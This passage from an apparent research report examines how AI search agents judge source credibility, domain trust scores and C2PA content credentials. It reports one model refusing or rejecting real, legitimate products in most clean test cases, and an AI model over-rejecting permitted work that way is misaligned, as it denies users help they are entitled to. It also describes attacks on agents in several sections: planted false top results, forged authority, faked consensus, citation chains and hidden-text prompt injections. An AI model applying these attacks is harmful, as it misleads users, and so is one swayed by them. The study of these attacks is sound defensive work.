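| Text and links over several months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

Text predicted credibility somewhat better than links, and each added information that the other lacked. GPT-5-mini alone did barely better than giving every site the same score, and its largest error was 0.765 on a scale that ends at 1. It declined to rate 330 of 1,722 domains (about 19%), almost always because it had too little information about them. With web search, it declined about 6%. Declining is the right response to an unknown site, but it leaves the agent without a score for the sites where one would be most useful.

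The 85% figure is less impressive than it looks because most of the labels come from phishing datasets, so it largely measures how well the method spots phishing sites. The method also still gets about one domain in seven wrong. Another experiment suggests that phishing and misinformation need separate scores. A model trained only on phishing labels got 76.4% of the full test set right, while one trained only on misinformation labels got 47.1%. The misinformation set is much smaller, which may explain part of the gap.

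Link-based scores also went out of date quickly. A model that used only links got 73.0% of labels right in the month it was trained on and 47.5% a month later. The accuracy of a model that used both text and links hardly changed. A developer who uses link-based scores would have to refresh them often.

Eldifrawi and colleagues asked whether reading individual articles more closely could improve a domain's score. They took 300 domains that Media Bias/Fact Check had graded, 100 at each credibility level, and 25,141 of their articles. The language model Llama 3.3 was given each article without the domain's name. It assessed whether the article was factual, biased or propagandistic and whether its title was honest, using Google search results to check the facts. The system gave recent articles more weight. An article's weight is 1 divided by one more than its age in years, counted from the domain's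 newest article, so an article from the newest year has a weight of 1 and one from nine years earlier has 0.1. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, turned the totals into a grade.

The system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's grade for 88.4% of domains, against 83.4% without the weighting. The weighting may not account for the whole difference, because in at least some of the comparisons the unweighted version used raw article counts and the weighted version used proportions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which read at most five articles per domain, matched the grade 58.9% of the time. The researchers also cite an audit of nine language models whose ratings agreed more closely with each other than with those of experts.

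The errors came from domains with few articles. The data contained only one Fox News article. It was neutral and factual, so the system rated the outlet as highly credible, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low. Another site had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The newest carried 71% of the total weight, and one wrong judgement about it changed the site's grade. No domain with eight or more articles got a wrong grade in the error analysis.

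### New sites, experts' pages and new owners

Reviewers and security services have no record of a new site, whether a careful publisher or an attacker set it up. Under TrustRank its score is zero if nobody links to it, as was true of more than 13 million of the 31 million AltaVista sites. If a developer treats that zero as a bad grade, the careful publisher's site is excluded, but ignoring the zero lets in the attacker's site too. Storing "unknown" as a separate value would be better. Gyöngyi and colleagues do something similar in a simpler scheme they use for comparison, which gives every unchecked page a score of one half.

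The most promising way to rate a new site is to read its content. Eldifrawi and colleagues tested their system on 60 domains with articles that Llama 3.3 had probably never seen, including 30 sites that appeared only after the model's release. It graded 92% of the domains correctly. But these sites all had articles to assess, while the guesthouse has only a price list and some photographs. An attacker who knows the method could also publish ten accurate articles before adding anything harmful.

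An expert's personal page is hard to score because the author's reputation is separate from the site's. Suppose a leading seismologist explains earthquake risk in Lisbon on a personal page. If a university hosts the page, a score for the whole site gives it the same grade as every student's page there. If she moves the text to a free blogging service, it gets the same grade as the pages of millions of other writers. Gyöngyi and colleagues excluded 22 of the 1,000 sites in their sample because they hosted personal pages and no single label fitted them. They note that scoring each page separately removes the problem, but the software has much less information about a single page than about a whole site.

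When a domain changes owners, the new owner gets the old owner's score. Other sites' links still point to the domain, so TrustRank keeps passing trust to it until those sites remove them. Giving recent articles extra weight corrects the score only slowly. If a site has 40 articles from last year by the old owner and ten from this year by the new one, Eldifrawi and colleagues' formula gives the old articles a combined weight of 20 and the new ones 10, so two thirds of the grade still comes from the old owner's articles. A developer could discard a score when the domain's registration changes, but a company can also be sold without any visible change to the registration.

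A single trust score is misleading for a site that is reliable on only one subject. Wu, Goel and Davison point out in *Topical TrustRank* that one set of seeds may cover some topics poorly and that TrustRank favours larger communities of sites. They divide the seeds by topic, calculate a trust score for each topic and combine these scores to rank a page. An agent knows what it is looking for, so the separate scores could be more useful to it than the combined one. A railway enthusiasts' site could then count as a good source on Lisbon's trams and an unknown one on vaccines. Dong and colleagues note that facts outside a site's main subject affect its accuracy score, so a business directory can earn a high score for facts about cities and countries.

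### Grades that depend on use

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of commonly discussed sources, which they grade by hand. Each source has a grade, such as "generally reliable", "no consensus" or "generally unreliable", and a short explanation. Some publishers have more than one entry. The editors consider articles by Forbes staff generally reliable and articles by its outside contributors generally unreliable, although both appear on the same domain. Fox News has a lower grade for politics and science than for other news.

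The grade also depends on what claim an editor wants the source to support. Even a publication that Wikipedia generally prohibits can be cited for an uncontroversial statement about itself. Similarly, the Lisbon hotel's own site is the best source for its check-in time but a poor one for whether the rooms are quiet.

Software that uses such a list tends to discard these conditions. CrediBench turns labels derived from Wikipedia's ratings into a set of 2,906 reliable and 1,029 unreliable domains. A single label for forbes.com will be wrong for either the articles by staff or the articles by contributors.

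Some systems grade only the root domain, the registered name without any subdomain or path. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, grade domains this way to evaluate the reports that research agents write. Their software collects every address a report cites, cuts each down to its root domain and removes duplicates. A language model then grades each domain from 1 to 10 for reputation and reliability. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, general commercial sites 4 to 6, and social media and unverified blogs 1 to 3. The report's score is the average grade divided by 10.

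Because the method removes duplicate domains, the score doesn't show how much a report relies on each source. Suppose a report cites one page on a government site with a grade of 10 and twelve posts on a blogging service with a grade of 2. The method averages the two domains' grades and gives a score of 0.6. Averaging over all thirteen citations would give 0.26.

Cutting the address down to its domain also removes evidence that could distinguish one author from another. A student's homepage and an official university report both get the university's 9 or 10, and the seismologist's blog gets the same low grade as any other blog on the service. DREAM scores finished reports, where such errors may partly cancel out over many citations. An agent that used the same grade to decide whether to rely on a single page would not benefit from that averaging.

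Scoring pages individually requires more evidence for each page, so the software built by Dong and colleagues groups pages that provide fewer than five facts with other pages from the same site and gives them a shared score. Pages with more facts can receive their own scores. The software also divides very large sources into smaller ones. A developer who adopts this approach should store the level at which each score was calculated, since a score shared across a whole site is much weaker evidence about any one page.

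## How language models judge sources, and how they are deceived

An agent without a list or a score still gives some sources more weight than others. Suppose the Lisbon agent finds a city council page and a blog post with different figures for the tourist tax. The name attached to each page can affect which figure the model chooses. Researchers call this a source preference and measure it by changing only the source's name and checking whether the answer changes. The preference presumably comes from the training data, since no developer wrote it as a rule. An attacker can exploit it by imitating the kind of source the model gives more weight.

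### Preferences among invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models. They invented both the facts and the sources so that the models could not rely on what they had learned about real ones. Each of the 7,440 pairs of tables describes one fictional person, building, product or other thing, but the two tables disagree on one value, such as a date of birth. The model chooses one of the two values by answering A or B.

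A model may lean towards one answer for reasons unrelated to the source. The researchers therefore ran each pair with and without source names, and defined the source preference as the difference:

SP = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown)

Here P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A, scaled so that P(A) and P(B) add up to 1. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.52 when neither table has a source, and 0.70 when table A is credited to a government registry and table B to a social media user. The preference for the registry is then 0.18, or 18 percentage points. The researchers averaged this figure over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models also favour answers based on their position.

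All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one marked as having no source. Across the models, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers, with named people and social media users last. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, so they treated popularity as a sign of credibility. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

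These preferences did not hold when the researchers repeated the less credible version. They paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting version from social media, and presented the social media version in three ways.

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, credited to two users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, credited to the same user | 30.0 points |
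| One table, credited to two users | 6.2 points |

When the social media version appeared in two tables, every model switched to it, even when both copies came from the same user and the second added no evidence. When it appeared in one table with two names, the models still preferred the government version. They responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the additional name. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, the original preference for government over social media was 3.4 points, and repetition shifted the result by 33.2 points.

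Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess each source's credibility and to disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. They got better results by training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers with and without a repeated table, and also instructing it to consider credibility. The effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2 on source types that the model had not seen in this training. Nobody knows yet whether this approach would also work on web pages, which are less tidy than tables.

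The experiment's artificial setup probably enlarges these effects. Both values were equally plausible, so the models had little basis for choosing besides the source and the number of copies, and they had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom used it, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order as before.

### Familiar names and imitations

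Real names have associations that invented ones lack. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or product offers with the same content but different source names. A model that judged only the content would have chosen each source equally often. Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly preferred some sources, and these models tended to rank the sources similarly. An attacker who learns which names one model favours could therefore probably use those names to deceive other models.

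Some of these preferences are sensible. Models chose a paper credited to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% when it was computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons involving electronics and 51% of those involving groceries.

In a more realistic test, the models chose among three real articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices largely followed the names. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried a favoured outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

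Instructions did work when they gave the model a criterion to apply. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. It seems easier to add a criterion than to remove one the model already applies.

Source names are easy to imitate. Models treated an outlet's name, web address and social media handle as the same source if they looked alike, but often missed the connection if they didn't. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by its full name, but in only 53% when it was identified by its handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could benefit from this reliance on appearance, though they did not test imitations. An allowlist rejects a near match, but a model may trust it as if it were the real outlet.

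A prestigious source can also make a false claim more persuasive to a model. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), all four models moved towards clearly false claims as the cited source became more authoritative, and they moved most when the source was the World Health Organization. The effect was small, and it reversed for claims stated in absolute terms, which the models resisted more strongly when the source was more authoritative, so an attacker can't rely on a famous name to make a false claim more convincing.

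### One false page among good ones

An agent on the web can usually compare several pages, which should make a single false page less dangerous. Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Web* with four artificial webs generated by GPT-5, containing 15,476 articles on 77 sites. They recorded which sites were reliable and which claims were true. They removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, which left 587 questions.

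The agent could search, see the title, snippet and domain of ten results, and open any article. It had up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. In half of the runs, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search's results and changed nothing else.

One question asks for the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four independent articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article, on a low-credibility site, gives $8.7 million, cites a nonexistent study and calls the lower figure a common mistake. In one run, GPT-4o read only this article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

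| Who answered | Correct, ordinary search | Correct, false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The agents hardly searched more when a false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with the article and 6.45 without it. The correct answer was often available in several places, but that doesn't help an agent that stops searching before it reads them.

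The results for people show that the questions were answerable, and Shah and Ozgur claim nothing more from them. People attempted 50 questions from one of the four webs, each in both conditions, so a first attempt may have helped with the second. All six models are OpenAI models from 2025 or earlier. The two smallest failed almost every question even without a false article, so the task is also hard for reasons unrelated to deception.

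Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models rely too heavily on the top result, but they did not try the false article in other positions. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) placed one unreliable page after five real search results and still misled most of the agents it tested. It used 300 test cases and 17 models. The unreliable page might contain misinformation, advertising, biased claims, harmful advice or a prompt injection.

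The agent's design greatly affected how often it gave unsafe answers. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of cases when the software searched once and passed it the results. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could search for itself, and to 57.4% in a "deep research" design that splits up the question and checks for gaps. The safest combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searching for itself, still gave the unsafe answer in 4.6% of cases. Misinformation was the most successful type of attack overall. GPT-5 resisted every prompt injection when it could search for itself, but other kinds of unreliable content misled it.

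Requiring GPT-4.1-mini to make more searches reduced its failure rate. It failed in about 74% of cases with no required number of searches, 50% when it had to make three, and 37% when it had to make nine. However, the unreliable page appeared only in the first search. An attacker whose pages also appeared in later searches would remove much of this benefit.

These rates do not show how often agents fail in daily use, because Dong, Guo and colleagues kept only test cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had already given the unsafe answer in a trial run. On the ordinary web, where nobody had planted anything, they found that content farms and similar sites supplied 380 of 8,933 top search results, or 4.3%. When an agent could search, its yes-or-no answer changed for 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

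### Forged authority and faked agreement

An attacker can use more than one page to fake a reputation. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of doing so in a test called SearchGEO, named after generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will use them. The test has 44 queries about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and in each the attacker wants the agent to recommend an invented product or service. The researchers used five modes of attack, one of which has two versions. They ran every query once with clean search results and once with each of the six resulting attacks, so each of the 13 models faced 308 cases.

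| Attack | What the attacker fakes | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Page content that visitors cannot see | 0.3% as a command, 2.4% as a statement | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | The summary in the search results | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | One page that looks institutional or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Faked consensus | Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
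| Citation chain | An authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The three most successful attacks contain no commands, so a filter that looks for commands in web pages would miss them.

The choice of model mattered more than the type of attack or the subject. Across all attacks, the success rate ranged from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% against Gemini-3-Flash. The number of searches does not explain the difference. GPT-5.4-mini made 1.36 searches per case, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 4.90, yet 9.1% of attacks against DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that the planted pages looked coordinated and used other pages to answer.

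An attack can influence an answer without winning a recommendation. The researchers scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's aim, from 0 to 1, and compared it with the same model's answer when given clean results. Among citation chains that failed, 15.0% still moved the answer by at least 0.3. A user would have no obvious reason to notice such a change.

The agents also overestimated the credibility of their own corrupted answers. For queries about consumer technology, they rated these answers at 0.61 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini, which was not told whether an attack had taken place, rated them at 0.30. A developer who asks an agent to review its own answer will therefore miss some of the damage.

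SearchGEO assumes that the attacker has already got the pages into the search results. The first search in every attack returned them, usually at the top. The 31.4% is therefore the risk once the agent sees the pages, and the study does not estimate how often an agent would see them. The study also assumes that the attacker controls no real high-authority domain, such as a government site, a university site or Wikipedia. The forged institutions had invented names and addresses, so a computed site score would have no record of them. An attacker who could publish on a real university's site might succeed more often, so this second assumption may make the figure too low.

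Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to write the fake pages and judge the answers, and it was also one of the models they tested. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the pages and check a sample of the judgements. Claude's judgements agreed with GPT-5.4-mini's, and the rewritten pages changed the result for GPT-5.4-mini in at most one case. Bias towards its own writing is therefore unlikely to explain its low failure rate.

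### Why repetition works in one experiment and not in another

Schuster and colleagues reversed their models' preferences by adding a second copy of the same table. Chen and colleagues showed Gemini-3-Flash one, two or three copies of a page from the same forged institution, and the success rate stayed roughly flat. When they instead faked consensus by adding different pages from apparently different sources, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Moving the three pages up or down the results made no significant difference.

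Schuster and colleagues tested open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, while SearchGEO tested repetition on only one model, the newer, commercial Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini-3-Flash may simply be better at ignoring exact copies, but this is a guess, because nobody has run it on Schuster and colleagues' tables or run the open-weight models on SearchGEO's repetition test.

Repetition could sway the answer more easily in the experiment with tables than in SearchGEO. In the tables experiment, one copy raised the social media version's share of the evidence from half to two thirds, and little else distinguished the two answers. In SearchGEO, copies made up only three of ten results, the rest were real pages about the subject, and the agent could search again.

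The measures also differ in sensitivity. Schuster and colleagues measured changes in the probability of an answer, including those too small to change the model's choice. Chen and colleagues counted only outright recommendations and had the model always pick its most probable wording. If copies raised the chance of a recommendation from 10% to 40%, the first measure would show a large effect and the second might show none. With only 44 queries, SearchGEO could also have missed a modest effect.

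The results conflict less than they seem to. In the experiment with tables, a second copy had almost the same effect under a new name as under the old one, so the models gave little weight to the number of sources. In SearchGEO, each additional page added both a new source and new text, so the rise from 39% to 77% doesn't show whether Gemini-3-Flash responded to the number of sources or to the variety of arguments.

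Later work suggests that the way software divides up text also affects how much weight models give it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words from one source as either a single record or four, without changing the words or their order. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the data. Merging text from four different sources into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points. The researchers used four small open-weight models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. Still, a harness that cuts a long page into four pieces may accidentally give the page's author extra influence.

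Removing exact copies before the model sees them would not stop an attacker who rewords the page. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on any remedy that relies on the text alone. Four hotel reviews by four guests could match, word for word, four reviews by one person with four accounts. A program that sees only the words cannot always tell these cases apart, because it receives the same input in both. It would need other evidence, such as signed proof of who wrote each review.

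### Recognising a bad source and discounting it

A model can identify the less reliable source and still follow it. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models identified the source with the better record 99% to 100% of the time, yet swapping the two sources' records changed the models' final choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models that were almost as good at recognising the better source relied on it much more. Testing only whether a model can identify the better source would miss this difference.

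Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap with false statistics. They gave six models a message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source reported a margin of error impossibly small for a survey of 2,400 people. When the models reviewed that claim alone, each identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the thread, the false statistics still made the source more influential, adding about 74% as much influence as valid statistics did across the three subjects tested.

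This is partly because models don't recognize the flaws. In the marketing example, no model found the specific flaw more than 23% of the time, even when it looked at the claim alone. The customer example is better evidence that models fail to use what they can detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible figure in 29% of those threads, and in about half of the threads where it did, it still endorsed the source.

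An instruction to check the statistics helped at least one of the models Pradhan and Goley tested to tell good statistics from bad, although they conclude that warnings produce only general scepticism. They measured a source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model follows the other sources, to 1, where it follows this one. The instruction lowered the influence of impossible figures on Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.43, but that of valid figures only from 0.68 to 0.63. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, valid figures lost slightly more influence than impossible ones, which fits Pradhan and Goley's conclusion. A general request to think critically had almost no effect on how any of the models treated the impossible figures.

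SearchGEO also suggests that specific instructions are more useful. Chen and colleagues gave three models a prompt that ranked types of evidence, required two or three independent sources for a claim and described the signs of an injection. Attack success fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini-3-Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. But an attacker can appear to meet the requirement for independent sources by publishing three pages that fake a consensus.

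Screening search results before an agent reads them can work better than warning the agent. Dong, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for this screening. It caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and roughly halved the attack success rate, while a reminder in the agent's prompt did little. Most of the pages it caught were not well disguised, and the researchers had not tried to disguise them, so a careful attacker would probably get more through.

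### When caution excludes legitimate sources

A model can avoid every fake by refusing to recommend anything unfamiliar. All the attackers' products in SearchGEO were invented, so such a model would get a perfect score. The main test cannot distinguish it from a model that examines evidence well, because none of the test's questions involve a product that is both new and genuine.

Chen and colleagues looked for this problem in a smaller experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Users can extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, and a bad skill recommendation can lead directly to installing malware. The researchers asked OpenClaw about skills for ten high-stakes tasks, with and without faked consensus in favor of a nonexistent skill.

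Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases with clean search results. In eight, it rejected OpenClaw, which is real, or the idea of using one of its skills. GPT-5.4-mini handled all ten well. Under attack, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill every time and supplied the command to install it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

The researchers repeated the attack in 18 cases across OpenClaw and two other systems with skills. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of the invented skills and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none. GPT-5.4-mini had fallen for only 0.8% of the attacks in the main test, so resistance in one field does not guarantee it in another. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT models rely more on what they learned in training than on search results. That would help with password managers, where the established products are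 well known, but less with skills that appeared after training.

The refusals also depended on the task. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the skill only read information, for example to summarise flight prices without booking anything, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped rejecting OpenClaw, but it still gave no useful answer in three of them. In 11 clean cases about another assistant and ordinary developer tools, it rejected none of the legitimate products. These samples are too small to show how common over-rejection is, but they show why a developer should test a cautious agent on real but little-known sources as well as on fakes.

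### A model's judgement as a trust level

Unlike a list, a model's judgment of reputation covers subjects that nobody has graded, and it can favour a medical journal on health without favouring it on everything. It could reasonably help an agent decide which of ten results to open first, or which of two museum closing times to report with a citation. If the judgment is wrong, the user can check the source and has lost little.

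A model's judgement of a source is much less suitable for deciding what an agent may do, because the source can influence that judgement. The model reads the source's text when judging it, so an attacker can add a credential, a false statistic or a second page that supports the first.

A developer could ask a separate model to grade the source by its name alone, before the agent opens the page. The page's text could not affect that grade, but a misleading name could. The grade would also contain little information about an obscure site, as GPT-5-mini's poor results with bare domain names in the previous section suggest. It also depends on how the developer asks for it. Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which source was more credible, and compared the answers with the preferences the models had shown when choosing between facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons across models and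 pairs of source types, the model had a significant preference for one source in its choices and for the other when asked.

An agent's trust in a source can also change when the source stays the same. When Chen and colleagues ran Gemini-3-Flash in OpenClaw's default harness, the success rate of forged authority rose by 31.8 percentage points, but it fell for the two other models they tried. A developer who replaces the model or the harness therefore changes how the agent weighs sources without editing any rule, whereas an allowlist changes only when someone edits it.

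Models have particular trouble with sources that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Shah and Ozgur left sites of medium credibility out of their artificial webs because models in early trials struggled to tell them apart from the rest. The guesthouse in Lisbon is that kind of source. The model has probably never encountered its name, so it judges the site mostly by its presentation, which a fraudster can copy from a real guesthouse.

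## Content credentials and other proofs of origin

Provenance is evidence of who made or published a piece of content and what has happened to it since. Many technical forms of provenance rely on digital signatures. The signer computes a signature for a file using a private key, which is a long secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that file. A fraudster can copy a guesthouse's photographs and descriptions but can't sign them as the guesthouse without its private key. Unlike a site's reputation, provenance can identify a signer without showing whether the signer is reliable.

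### What an encrypted connection proves

An agent already receives one proof of origin whenever it opens an https address. The server presents a certificate from a certificate authority (an organisation that browsers rely on to vouch for keys), which links a public key to a domain name. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key, and encryption stops anyone in between from reading or changing the traffic. To get a basic certificate, an applicant only has to show control of the domain, for example by placing a specified file on the site.

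The connection therefore proves control of the domain and nothing about the text's author. A fraudster who registers a name similar to the guesthouse's can get a certificate for it just as easily. On the booking site, one certificate covers both the payment form and the guests' reviews. Some certificates, issued after more thorough checks, also name a company, but they don't identify who wrote a given page either.

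The proof also applies only to the connection. A search snippet reaches the harness over an encrypted connection to the search company, and that connection doesn't prove anything about the site the text came from. If someone copies the guesthouse's page to another server, the copy arrives under that server's certificate. Content credentials avoid this limit because they can stay with the file when it is copied.

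### What a content credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It publishes the standard for content credentials, which are signed provenance records attached to a file. Version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026) describes how software creates these records. Suppose the owner of the Lisbon guesthouse photographs a room with a phone that supports the standard.

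1. The phone writes assertions, which are statements about the photograph, such as the camera model or the edits made so far.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the bytes it covers. An assertion containing this hash, called a hard binding, ties the record to this image.
3. It lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key.
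5. If it can, it sends the signature to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement that the signature existed at that time.
6. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, the technical name for a content credential, and embeds the manifest in the image file.

If the owner later brightens the picture, the original hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard makes a new manifest with a new hash and lists the original photograph as an ingredient. It should also keep the original photograph's manifest. A validator, the program that checks credentials, can compare only the newest manifest's hash with the finished picture. The editing program must validate the original photograph when adding it as an ingredient, and record the result.

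The signer in this example is the phone or the editing program, not the owner of the guesthouse. Since version 2.0, from 2024, C2PA's own trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software. The claim also separates the signer's own statements from those the signer gathered from elsewhere. If the owner types the caption "quiet courtyard room", it belongs in the gathered list, and the specification does not attribute it to the signer. A developer who overlooks this could present the owner's advertising as something the phone's manufacturer vouches for. A named person or organisation can add their own signature to a list of assertions through a separate specification, *Identity Assertion*.

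A trust list contains the certificate authorities whose certificates a validator accepts. Every validator must include C2PA's list for signers and its separate list for time-stamping authorities. C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products, also covers the time-stamping list (C2PA, 2025). Users may be able to add other authorities, or keep an "address book" of individual certificates they trust. Unlike an allowlist of domains, C2PA's signer list contains no judgement about what a signer publishes.

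### How a validator checks a credential

C2PA lists the phases of validation in "no particular order". The table arranges them in a practical one, starting with finding the manifest.

| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Find the manifest in the file, or at an address that the file or server supplies | There is no credential, or the validator cannot reach it |
| Read the claim | The record is damaged, incomplete or ambiguous |
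| Check the signature with the signer's public key | Someone changed the claim, or the signature does not belong to it |
| Trace the signer's certificate to a trust list | The signature may be genuine, but no authority on the list vouches for the signer |
| Compare the time of signing with the certificate's dates | The certificate was not in force, or it has expired and no usable time stamp shows that the signature is older |
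| Ask whether the issuer has revoked the certificate | The issuer has withdrawn it, perhaps because of a stolen key or a faulty product |
| Compare each assertion with its hash in the claim | Someone altered a statement after signing |
| Check the ingredients | Part of the recorded history is missing or does not match |
| Hash the content and compare | Someone changed the file, or the manifest belongs to another file |

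A manifest can reach three states. It is well-formed if its contents follow the rules. It is valid if the signature also matches, the certificate was in force and the validator has not found the certificate revoked. It is trusted if the certificate also leads back to a trust list. A developer who accepts every valid manifest would therefore accept one from a signer that no listed authority vouches for.

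The harness should store the reason for a failure, since different reasons call for different responses. A hash that doesn't match may only mean that a website resized a photograph, while a revoked certificate casts doubt on everything signed with it. Under C2PA, a validator that skips the revocation check returns an informational code rather than a failure code, and the manifest can still count as trusted.

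C2PA advises software not to display data from invalid manifests, and requires a warning if the software displays it anyway. An agent needs the same protection, because a model that receives the statement that a photo was "taken in Lisbon" without the warning may treat it as fact.

### Text, web pages and the agent's tools

Much work on provenance concerns pictures and sound. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), for example, defines media as images, audio or video. C2PA also covers PDF files and common office documents, and version 2.3 added plain text. A program can append the manifest to the text as invisible characters, which are supposed to survive copying and pasting.

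Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification, from April 2026, defines three ways to attach a manifest to text, covering plain text, structured text and HTML (the code of web pages), according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. The software package *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.0* puts the manifest between marker lines inside a comment, which browsers don't display. C2PA's implementation guidance also allows a publisher to keep the manifest in an outside repository, and a web server can give the manifest's address when it sends a page.

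The standard covers text, but an agent's tools can easily discard the credentials. A converter that turns a page into plain text usually drops comments, including any that contain a credential. A filter that removes invisible characters, which is a sensible defence against hidden instructions, also removes a credential made of them. To use credentials, the harness has to validate the original file before it converts or filters anything. A search snippet alone isn't enough for validation, because the hash covers a longer text.

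Web pages that change often are harder to sign. Every new guest review on the booking site changes the page, so a hash of the whole page no longer matches. The site could sign the page again each time, but its signature would then cover strangers' text. It could leave the reviews out of the hash, but then the signature would not protect them. Signing each review separately avoids both problems if the agent's tools can keep the reviews apart.

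Devices and institutions have begun to sign files. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues examined images from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, a Nikon camera and a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State. These examples don't show how much of the web carries credentials.

It is unclear whether any commercial agent or search tool reads credentials. The search results that Chen and colleagues and Anthropic describe have no field for a validation result, so a model that receives only those results cannot use a credential on the page. A developer could add validation to the harness with existing open-source software.

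### Stripped files, false statements and signed injections

Websites commonly shrink and recompress images that people upload, and may also delete the attached data. If the booking site does this to the guesthouse owner's signed photograph, the credential disappears, although nobody has tried to deceive anyone. Even if the site kept the manifest, the recompressed image would no longer match the hash.

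Slides by C2PA (2024) present soft bindings as a way to recover stripped data. A soft binding identifies a picture by its content instead of its exact bytes. It can be an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, which is a code computed from features of the picture that survive resizing. A validator uses it to look up the original manifest in a repository. This works only if someone stored the manifest there, and it gives weaker evidence than a matching hash. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites security research in which content made to match a legitimate file's soft binding could inherit that file's provenance. C2PA forbids software to use a soft binding in place of a hard one.

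A false statement passes every check if the signer made it before signing. For example, the guesthouse could sign a page that promises silence at night while a bar operates downstairs. *Authenticated Contradictions* explains that a valid signature links statements to a key and shows that nobody has modified them since signing, but doesn't show that they are true. C2PA's guiding principles limit it to checking whether provenance data belongs to the file, is correctly formed and is free from tampering, not whether the data is good or bad. The signature can still help, because a guest who can prove that the guesthouse made the promise has better grounds for a refund.

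Signing a page does not remove an injection. If the owner's web designer has hidden an instruction for agents in the page and the owner signs it, the hash covers both the instruction and the room prices. A validator will correctly report that the page has not changed since it was signed, but this gives an agent no reason to follow the instruction.

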